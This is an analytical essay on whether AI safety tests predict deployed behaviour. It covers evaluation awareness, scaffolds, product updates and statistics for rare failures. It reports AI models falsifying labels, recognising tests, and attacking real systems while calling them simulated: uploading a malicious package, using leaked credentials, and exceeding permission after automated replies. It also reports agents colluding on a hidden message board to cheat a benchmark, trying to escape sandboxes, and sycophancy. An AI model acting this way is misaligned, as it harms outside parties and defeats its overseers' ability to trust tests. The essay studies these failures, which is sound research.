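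Astra misbehaved at low rates in Apollo Research's tests, but its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the same high setting was 27.7 percent. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo had little time for testing and, given this and the mentions of evaluation, did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Apollo had said more about Sol in July, when it found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

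A simple calculation shows how much misbehaviour recognition could hide. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share r of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at rate b in the others. The test will measure (1 − r) × b, so:

b = measured rate / (1 − r)

If Astra recognised the labelling test in 50.6 percent of runs, its rate in the other runs would be about 0.34 percent (0.17 / 0.494). That is twice the measured rate but still about a hundredth of Sol's 36 percent. For Astra's rate in those other runs to equal Sol's, it would have to recognise the test in about 99.5 percent of runs.

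Such a high figure could be right, given how easily GPT-5.2 identified scheming tests when asked. If Astra usually didn't mention the test when it recognised it, the 0.17 percent would be very weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. However, Sol took the same test and still falsified labels. Recognition could explain the whole difference only if Astra nearly always recognised the test and this restrained it much more than it restrained Sol. A real improvement is at least as plausible, but Apollo's test can't show how large it is.

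The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite concern, that its test might overstate the danger. Astra attacked outside targets in 12 percent of the institute's simulated cybersecurity runs, but its reasoning often included doubts about whether the environment was real and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they aren't real, its attack rate in comparable real situations could be close to zero.

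The institute took the result seriously because other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated. In a group of runs likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the limits of its assignment in its reasoning every time, but often exceeded them anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

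UK AISI gave Claude models AI research tasks in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute asked readers to interpret these results cautiously, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Suspicion of a test could therefore have made Opus 4.7's rate misleadingly low, whereas it could have made Astra's 12 percent misleadingly high.

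### When the test was real

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the tests, in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

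In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages, installed it. The model used leaked credentials from one of these systems to enter that company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it.

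Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims "about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed." It now attributes the incidents partly to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude tried to hide what it was doing or had a goal beyond the exercise. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

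Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of behaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to solve within the permitted limits and that contained signs of both simulation and reality. The failure therefore came from a gap in what the tests covered, as well as from how the model judged whether it was being tested.

Models responded to being tested in a different way in OpenAI's July incident, when they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents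 that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

According to Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, the agents used the board to help each other cheat on the ExploitGym benchmark, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. Their attention to how the test was scored made their behaviour worse, so evaluators can't assume that a model will behave well because it knows it is being graded.

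### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

In one of several tests of Mythos 5's statements about the simulation, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the surrounding events. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but not while it was working on the task.

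The researchers then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, with or without the new evidence. When the model was told outright that the target was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

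Other models responded differently. The behaviour of an internal Anthropic research model did depend on what its reasoning said about the setting. It had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when researchers replayed the same point, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. It always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the setting was real, and never when the inserted statement said the setting was simulated.

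Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that its target was a real company but justified the attack by saying that the organisers had authorised it.

| What researchers added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
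| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A model's statement that the setting is fake can therefore mislead evaluators in either direction. If the model then attacks something in a test, evaluators can't dismiss the attack as harmless play, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about the real internet. They also can't assume that the model would attack a real target, because the research model stopped whenever its reasoning stated that the setting was real. Good behaviour after such a statement is also ambiguous, because the model might have behaved well anyway.

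Asking the model directly is inconclusive. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the question included a promise that its operators wouldn't read the reply. Removing runs in which the model mentions a test helps only a little. Researchers at Anthropic chose the main examples for another audit from runs without such mentions, but they don't consider this enough to show that the model would act the same way in real use.

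Training may encourage models to assume that a setting is fake when they are unsure, because many training environments are simulations and that assumption has usually been correct. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application wasn't real. The rate fell over the course of training. Anthropic has not found a single cause for the model's behaviour in the incident.

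Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents and run newer models in them. In 150 runs of the main scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was fake. The results therefore have the same weakness as the UK institute's test of Astra. They suggest that the newer models are safer than Mythos 5, but they can't show how often those models would attack a real system.

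How models compare also depends on the scenario. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all of Anthropic's other production models in every replication. But in the tests of whether a model would try to leave its sandbox, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic regards it as a problem in itself when models treat harmful actions as acceptable in a simulation, because they can't reliably tell whether a setting is real. A more useful goal is a model that keeps to its assignment whether or not it thinks the setting is real, and evaluators can test for this without knowing what the model believes. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic reminded it of its limits immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A short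 test that states a rule just before the model has a chance to break it would therefore overestimate how well the model follows that rule during a long task.

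## What changes between the tested model and the product people use?

A test result applies to one configuration, meaning a model with a particular scaffold, instructions and safeguards, and customers often use a different one. Product developers write the standing instructions, choose the tools, decide what the model remembers about each user and how long it reasons, and add filters and monitors. Details like these can change behavior even when the model stays the same. Mythos 5, for example, obeyed a reminder of its limits far more often when the reminder came just before its next action.

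The way evaluators group contexts determines which condition then fails. If they count the product's added instructions as part of the context, the test never covered that context, so the overlap condition fails. If they group contexts only by what the user asked for, the same request gets a different response in the product, so the same-response condition fails. If the developer changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or makes it reason less, even an identical context can produce a different response, so grouping contexts more finely doesn't help.

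### Tests can look worse or better than the product

OpenAI ran many of Astra's tests on configurations that ordinary customers don't get. To measure the model's own behaviour, it tested Astra on hard prompts, jailbreaks and respect for restrictions without the production safeguards. It also ran the deception tests without the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage deception. These results probably overstate how often customers will encounter the behaviour. Astra's exploit scores also came from a version with special access for approved security work, which OpenAI describes as "not the default production configuration."

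The confirmation policy narrowed Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, both on unapproved purchases and across all misaligned outcomes in the simulated workplace tasks. Sol's overall rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. A forecast of how two models' rates compare therefore won't hold if new instructions help one model much more than the other. New instructions can also change which model does better. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, did slightly worse than Sol without the policy (19.7 against 18.8 percent) and slightly better with it (7.2 against 8.0 percent), though differences this small could be due to chance.

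New features can add risks that the original tests missed. In late September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer, handles recurring work and follows up by text message, email or Slack. But when OpenAI reran several of Astra's alignment tests with longer time budgets or in the new scaffold, most results barely changed. Astra tried to get around warnings in 15 to 17 percent of runs, whether its simulated deadline was four minutes or a year away.

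OpenAI also wrote new tests for the new features. An always-on agent gets one job after another, and permission for one job may not extend to the next. In one test, Astra did a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. With five tasks in between, OpenAI flagged 8.6 percent of samples for moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, it flagged 19.7 percent. It found no severe breaches. A single-task test could not have revealed this increase. OpenAI notes that this can also happen in ordinary coding sessions with several instructions in a row, so the older product may have had the problem too.

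### What a test of the model alone leaves open

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn this into a general argument. Some of them also wrote *The Evaluation Differential*. They write deployed behaviour as:

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S is the scaffold (in the earlier formulas, S was the test-or-deployment setting), and C covers the users, the kind of work and the human oversight. In the paper's hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The model behaves differently in the two hospitals even though its weights are identical, so no test of the weights alone can distinguish the two deployments.

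The argument in this form is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how large the differences are. If most scaffolds changed behaviour only slightly, a developer could safely ignore them. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that scaffolds matter.

In an audit of 16 public benchmarks, two outside coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of working with a user, such as whether it tests how a model handles an unclear request. None of the 16 measured whether the model helps users check its answer, for instance by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench got even partial credit for testing whether users can steer how the model works. Even WildBench, which takes its tasks from more than a million real conversations, grades only one response per task.

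Vishwarupe and colleagues took their eight aspects mainly from research on how people work with computers, and they accept that a different list would reveal different gaps. The audit covers only published benchmarks, so it doesn't show what developers test privately. OpenAI's test of chained tasks, for example, does measure behaviour over a long working session.

The second is an experiment with three models and four scaffolds, each a different system prompt. The researchers gave every combination 15 medical, legal and technical prompts, 12 of which left out something the model needed to know. Raters who didn't know which scaffold was used scored how well each response helped the user verify the answer.

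| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Asks for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Proposes a plan and waits for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| States its uncertainty and assumptions, and suggests checks | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The scores are averages over the 12 incomplete prompts, with a maximum of 2. The verification scaffold raised Claude's score from near the bottom of the scale to the top and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Llama scored lower with the scaffold than without it, though its differences could be due to chance. Someone who chose a model by its plain chatbot score would pick Llama, even though Claude is the better choice for use with the verification scaffold.

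This is good evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, but weak evidence about the size of the effect in real products. Each average comes from only 12 prompts. The last scaffold also asks for almost exactly what the coders scored, so Claude's perfect score partly measures how well it follows instructions. GPT-4o's scores stayed flat, but it can respond to the scaffold, as it does in an illustrative conversation that the paper includes separately from the experiment.

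In Vishwarupe and colleagues' data, Claude did much better in the verification scaffold than as a plain chatbot. This is evidence against their suggestion that a result from a simpler setting gives an upper limit on how well the deployed system will do. The confirmation policy similarly improved Sol's performance.

They anticipate the objection that only tests of the model alone are cheap and comparable enough to use widely. In response, they propose comparing models inside the same fixed scaffolds and reporting each result for a specific combination of model, scaffold and setting. This would make comparisons fairer, but a developer about to release one product would learn more by testing it in the scaffold customers will get.

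### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A product can keep its name while the model inside it changes. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the spring of 2024 and had made five major updates to it by the following spring. OpenAI published system cards for big launches, so someone who read GPT-4o's card in the spring of 2025 was reading about an earlier version.

The update that finished rolling out on April 25 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had received three kinds of evidence before launch:

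- Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off," though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the quantitative results and the testers' impressions, and it launched because trial users had reacted positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

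The trial users used the new model in the real product, so the same-response condition probably held. The main failure was that OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured whether people liked the responses, while OpenAI later judged the model by whether the responses were good for them. Flattery can score well on the first measure and badly on the second. The launch tests also had no sycophancy grader, so OpenAI had no rate of sycophancy to compare before and after release and could not meet the same-measurement condition for that behaviour.

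The fresh-test condition was also in doubt, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for this update and used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. The trial users' ratings were new, but training had already pushed the model towards responses that earn a thumbs-up.

In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

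On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and the next day it began restoring the old model. GPT-4o's users had three configurations in under a week, and a misbehaviour rate measured on one would not have applied to the others. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launch and to let such problems block a release.

### Sixteen hours of old instructions

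Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that late the previous day, an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions had brought back an old set the company had meant to retire. The old instructions were live for 16 hours.

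xAI tested Grok with parts of the instructions removed and traced the behaviour to three lines. The lines told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to repeat hateful views from earlier in the same thread.

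The overlap condition failed because a test run with the intended instructions would have covered none of the contexts that Grok received during those 16 hours. An evaluator who grouped cases by the user's post would instead see a same-response failure, because Grok now replied differently to the same post. Testing the old instructions on friendly threads might also have missed the problem, since a rule to match a conversation's tone does the most damage when the conversation is hateful.

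The explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a coding mistake. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend the company had also deliberately added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder notes that xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, but the two causes are hard to separate because the scaffold experiment found that models can respond very differently to the same instructions. Another model given Grok's instructions might still have refused to praise Hitler.

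### Problems that a developer's own tests can't reproduce

Grok's failure was obvious within hours, but Anthropic took much longer to explain a decline in Claude Code, its coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three separate product changes in March and April. The changes did not affect the model weights or the API, through which other companies' software uses the model.

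The first change lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks. The second was a bug in how the software stored and reused earlier work. The third was an instruction to be less wordy. Together with other edits to the prompt, it made the model write worse code, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

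Each change affected different users at different times, so users' complaints looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic writes that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. An evaluation of the weights through the API might have given the same score throughout, and that score would have been accurate for the API.

### Rates that move during one deployment

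Less visible adjustments may have similar effects in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues found drift in ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates using weekly data on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between models, but above the 75th percentile it varied more between models. They excluded GPT-5.4 because their data covered too little of its deployment.

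As they caution, OpenAI was also changing the system prompt and other settings, so the comparison can't separate changes in what users asked for from changes in the product. Chance probably also contributed. If the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled from GPT-5.2's seven weeks were spread evenly, a category with 17 cases per 100,000 would have about five cases a week, and random variation would often make that three or seven.

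A rate measured over two weeks may not hold afterward, whatever the cause, so a forecast for GPT-5.4 that was accurate in its two-week window in March could have been wrong by the summer.

### When to test again

An evaluation result stays valid until something it depends on changes, however old it is. If a model writes a working exploit once during testing, that remains proof that the tested configuration could do it. But a forecast of how often the model will do something after release can become outdated within days if the developer edits its instructions or if people start using it differently, as a later section discusses.

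| What changes | What the old results still support | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, even under the same product name | Claims about the old version | Every result that the release decision relied on |
| Instructions or reasoning settings | What the model could do in the old configuration | How often it misbehaves, with the exact new settings |
| Tools, memory or length of tasks | Behaviour on work that doesn't use the new feature | Old tests with the feature on, and new tests for what it makes possible |
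| Filters or monitors | How the model behaves without them | Harmful requests that get through and harmless ones that don't |
| Nothing the developer did | Failure rates for each kind of request | The mix of recent requests |

Developers should test the combination of changes they intend to ship. The GPT-4o update and Claude Code's instruction to be less wordy both involved changes that did harm in combination. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten optional changes can combine in 1,024 ways. To test a change of instructions, a developer could replay recent conversations through the same model with the old instructions and with the new ones. The requests and the weights would be identical, so any difference in the results would come from the instructions or from chance.

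OpenAI has also built tests from real failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, it paused internal use and turned the failures into new evaluations. It reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, which is some evidence that improvements on such tests carry over to real use. It also says that test tasks should match real ones in length as well as type.

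Retesting after every small edit is practical only if the tests are small. Suppose a developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled failure rate at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent on ordinary prompts takes about 23,500 responses from each configuration, while detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent on hard prompts takes about 200. Hard prompts are a poor guide to the overall failure rate, but they can reveal a change in the product with far fewer responses. They won't reveal a change that affects only ordinary work, so the developer still needs to monitor failure rates in real use.

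## Can tests show that a rare failure will not happen?

Monitoring after release works for failures that are common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate in the meantime. If a failure would be catastrophic even once, the developer needs evidence before release, and the best available is often a test in which the failure never occurred. Such a test can show that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of cases tested, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

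### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In Apollo's labelling test, for example, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs of one version of the prompt. If those runs were independent, Astra's rate of false labels on that prompt is probably below 3 in 20,000, or 15 per 100,000.

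| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the rate | Failures this would allow in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 3 million |
| 20,000 | 15 per 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 per 10 million | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test provides no evidence of that.

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such failure (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095). After release, 100 million conversations would produce about ten.

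A clean result from a test of that size should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model has this flaw. A clean result is certain if the flaw is absent and about 90 percent likely if it is present, so the evaluator should lower that estimate only to about 47.5 percent.

### Finding a failure nobody has defined

The 3/n rule applies to a failure that a grader can recognise. Williams and colleagues also wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had developed any new kind of misbehaviour, so they had to work out how common such misbehaviour would need to be for their audit to find it.

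The researchers had about 700,000 real conversations and assumed that the audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in at least ten of them. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5 percent chance of missing at least one, or 0.5 percent for each kind. The detection threshold is the rate at which a behaviour has only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in fewer than ten conversations. That rate is 2.86 per 100,000 conversations, or about 0.003 percent, which would produce 20 cases on average among the 700,000.

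Much rarer behaviours would usually go undetected. One that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about an 83 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times in the sample, yet it would occur 10,000 times in a billion conversations.

The threshold also depends on the audit finding everything that reaches ten cases. If the audit found only half of the cases and had to find ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

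### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Evaluators can learn more from a test that finds no failures if they measure how likely each prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, called the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that gets a refusal on one try might get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries.

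They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the riskiest prompts the share S(ψ) scoring above ψ often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. In the invented example below, evaluators have tested 1,000 prompts and want to predict the results for 100,000.

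| How rare the prompt is | Score | Chance of a harmful response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Extrapolated |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Extrapolated |

To test the method, the researchers had a model write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses responses that give the same instructions in different words.

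The "deployment" prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, so the experiment shows that the method can handle more prompts, but not that it can handle a change in what people ask. The method also requires a test that includes the kinds of prompts that will turn out to be riskiest.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the method can fail on real prompts. They used conversations labelled "toxic" from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

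They trace such errors partly to the curve, which may bend where the method assumes a straight line, and partly to rare kinds of prompts that the test lacks. If a model's scores on common prompts are only weakly related to its scores on rare ones, a forecaster who sees only the common prompts cannot predict the scores on the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the average squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training prompts have to include the rare kinds, so a developer would still need to know roughly what to look for.

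### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem where they could check the answers. They gave very small language models simple random text, such as strings of Spanish words, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

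The researchers compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples them more often, and gives each one less weight to correct for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token. They split each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,000 real patterns into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

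Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so it returns an estimate of zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton had used the known true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates, which removed the zeros. A developer testing a real model wouldn't have those probabilities, and might mistake a zero for evidence of safety.

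Activation extrapolation avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that approaches the rare event in stages. To estimate a one-in-a-million event, for instance, evaluators could keep the most extreme tenth of cases, generate more like them, and repeat. Six stages of one tenth each multiply to one in a million. Their method was less biased than activation extrapolation on two of the three small models and about equally biased on the third. Activation extrapolation can still be the better choice if underestimating a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

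Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied a similar staged method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only the models' responses. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But the method builds its prompts from random points in another model's representation of words. Eshra and colleagues say these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The probabilities are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

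### Sampling risky responses more often

A model may respond harmfully to a prompt so rarely that asking a few times won't reveal it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked each one 10,000 times. An attacker can ask repeatedly, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

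To avoid sampling each question 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusals. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σᵢ [p(responseᵢ) / q(responseᵢ)] × hᵢ

Here k is the number of responses, p and q are the probabilities of a response under the original and unsafe models, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If the evaluators had instead sampled 500 responses from the original model, they would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful response.

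These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader, and the unsafe version must produce the same kinds of harm as the original. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a related method that blends a model with an unsafe one, measures how often the blend fails, and extends the trend back to the original. A commenter describes how the estimate could be far too low. If the unsafe model tends to produce one insult and the original tends to produce another, blending them makes only the first insult more common, so the trend doesn't account for the second.

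An accurate estimate for one prompt may also poorly predict the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, the riskiest rewording raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700. Estimates from 30 percent of the reworded questions predicted the worst case among the other 70 percent well. This was an easy test, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and could include other wordings of the same questions.

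Evaluators can also oversample risky prompts instead of risky responses, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future deployment simulations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can vary. Their method starts with random versions of a problem, learns which details cause wrong answers, and samples those details more often. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many responses for an equally precise estimate. But the method needs some failures to learn from, so it is hardest to use when a test has found none. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to study.

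Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation over searching for severe failures, partly because deliberately causing many of them could do harm even during a test.

### When one flaw causes many failures

Kim and colleagues' method works because failures cluster. On one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of a model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A single detail accounted for 86 percent of another model's failures on a different problem, and 81 percent of a third model's. The models' mistakes were clearly related, though the clustering would be weaker in single answers. The researchers had each model answer repeatedly and took a majority vote, which removes random mistakes.

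Millions of people may use the same AI model, so a flaw in it can affect everyone whose request triggers it. By contrast, 10,000 accountants who each make occasional mistakes probably won't all make the same one on the same morning. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and persisted in later models. At GPT-5.4's observed rate, it would occur about 350,000 times in a billion responses.

Clustering weakens the evidence from a clean test. Suppose evaluators run one million test conversations, made up of 10,000 groups of 100 similar ones, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The formula for effective sample size gives:

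1,000,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 48,000

Using this number in the 3/n rule gives an approximate upper limit of 62 per million, up from 3 per million. If the members of each group always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 10,000 separate cases, and the limit would be 300 per million.

Evaluators can't estimate the correlation between failures from a test that had none. They have to use a figure from more common failures and check how much the limit changes if that figure is wrong.

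If evaluators draw a million conversations at random from the much larger number held in March, the 3/n limit holds for March even if failures cluster, because each conversation is drawn independently. The limit may not hold for April, when a trigger absent in March could appear in thousands of conversations.

Clustering also changes what a developer should prepare for. If the failure happens on average once in 10 million conversations, a deployment of 100 million should produce about ten failures. If they are independent, the developer will almost certainly see at least one. But suppose the failure happens only when a widely used tool returns an unusual error, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring during the deployment and would cause 1,000 failures. The average is still ten, but the developer has a 99 percent chance of seeing none and a 1 percent chance of seeing 1,000.

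### Contexts that did not exist during the test

The estimates from all these methods apply only to the source of prompts that evaluators choose. Evaluators can give a rare context more weight if they know how common it will be, but they can't do this for a tool that nobody has built yet. Extrapolation has the same problem, because the riskiest prompts in current conversations may not resemble those for a future tool. Williams and colleagues accept that even weighted sampling would not be enough if a model's new abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

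This gap in overlap can matter far more than the size of the test. Suppose a million test conversations without a failure set an upper limit of 3 per million on the failure rate, but one in every 1,000 future conversations uses a tool that was not in the tests. If the model could fail every time it uses that tool, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 1,003 per million.

Wu and Hilton suggest drawing test inputs from a source so broad that anything the model might receive in deployment has some chance of appearing. In principle, evaluators could then find out whether a catastrophic response is possible in contexts nobody has encountered yet. But the probability of a failure under such a broad source would not predict how often people will encounter it, and nobody has shown that existing methods work at that scale on a frontier model.

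The developer can instead give the new tool to a small group first. If 100,000 independent conversations with the tool produced no failures, the limit for such conversations would fall to 3 per 100,000, and the overall limit would return to about 3 per million. This still assumes that later users will use the tool as the first group did.

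## What happens when developers, users and attackers react?

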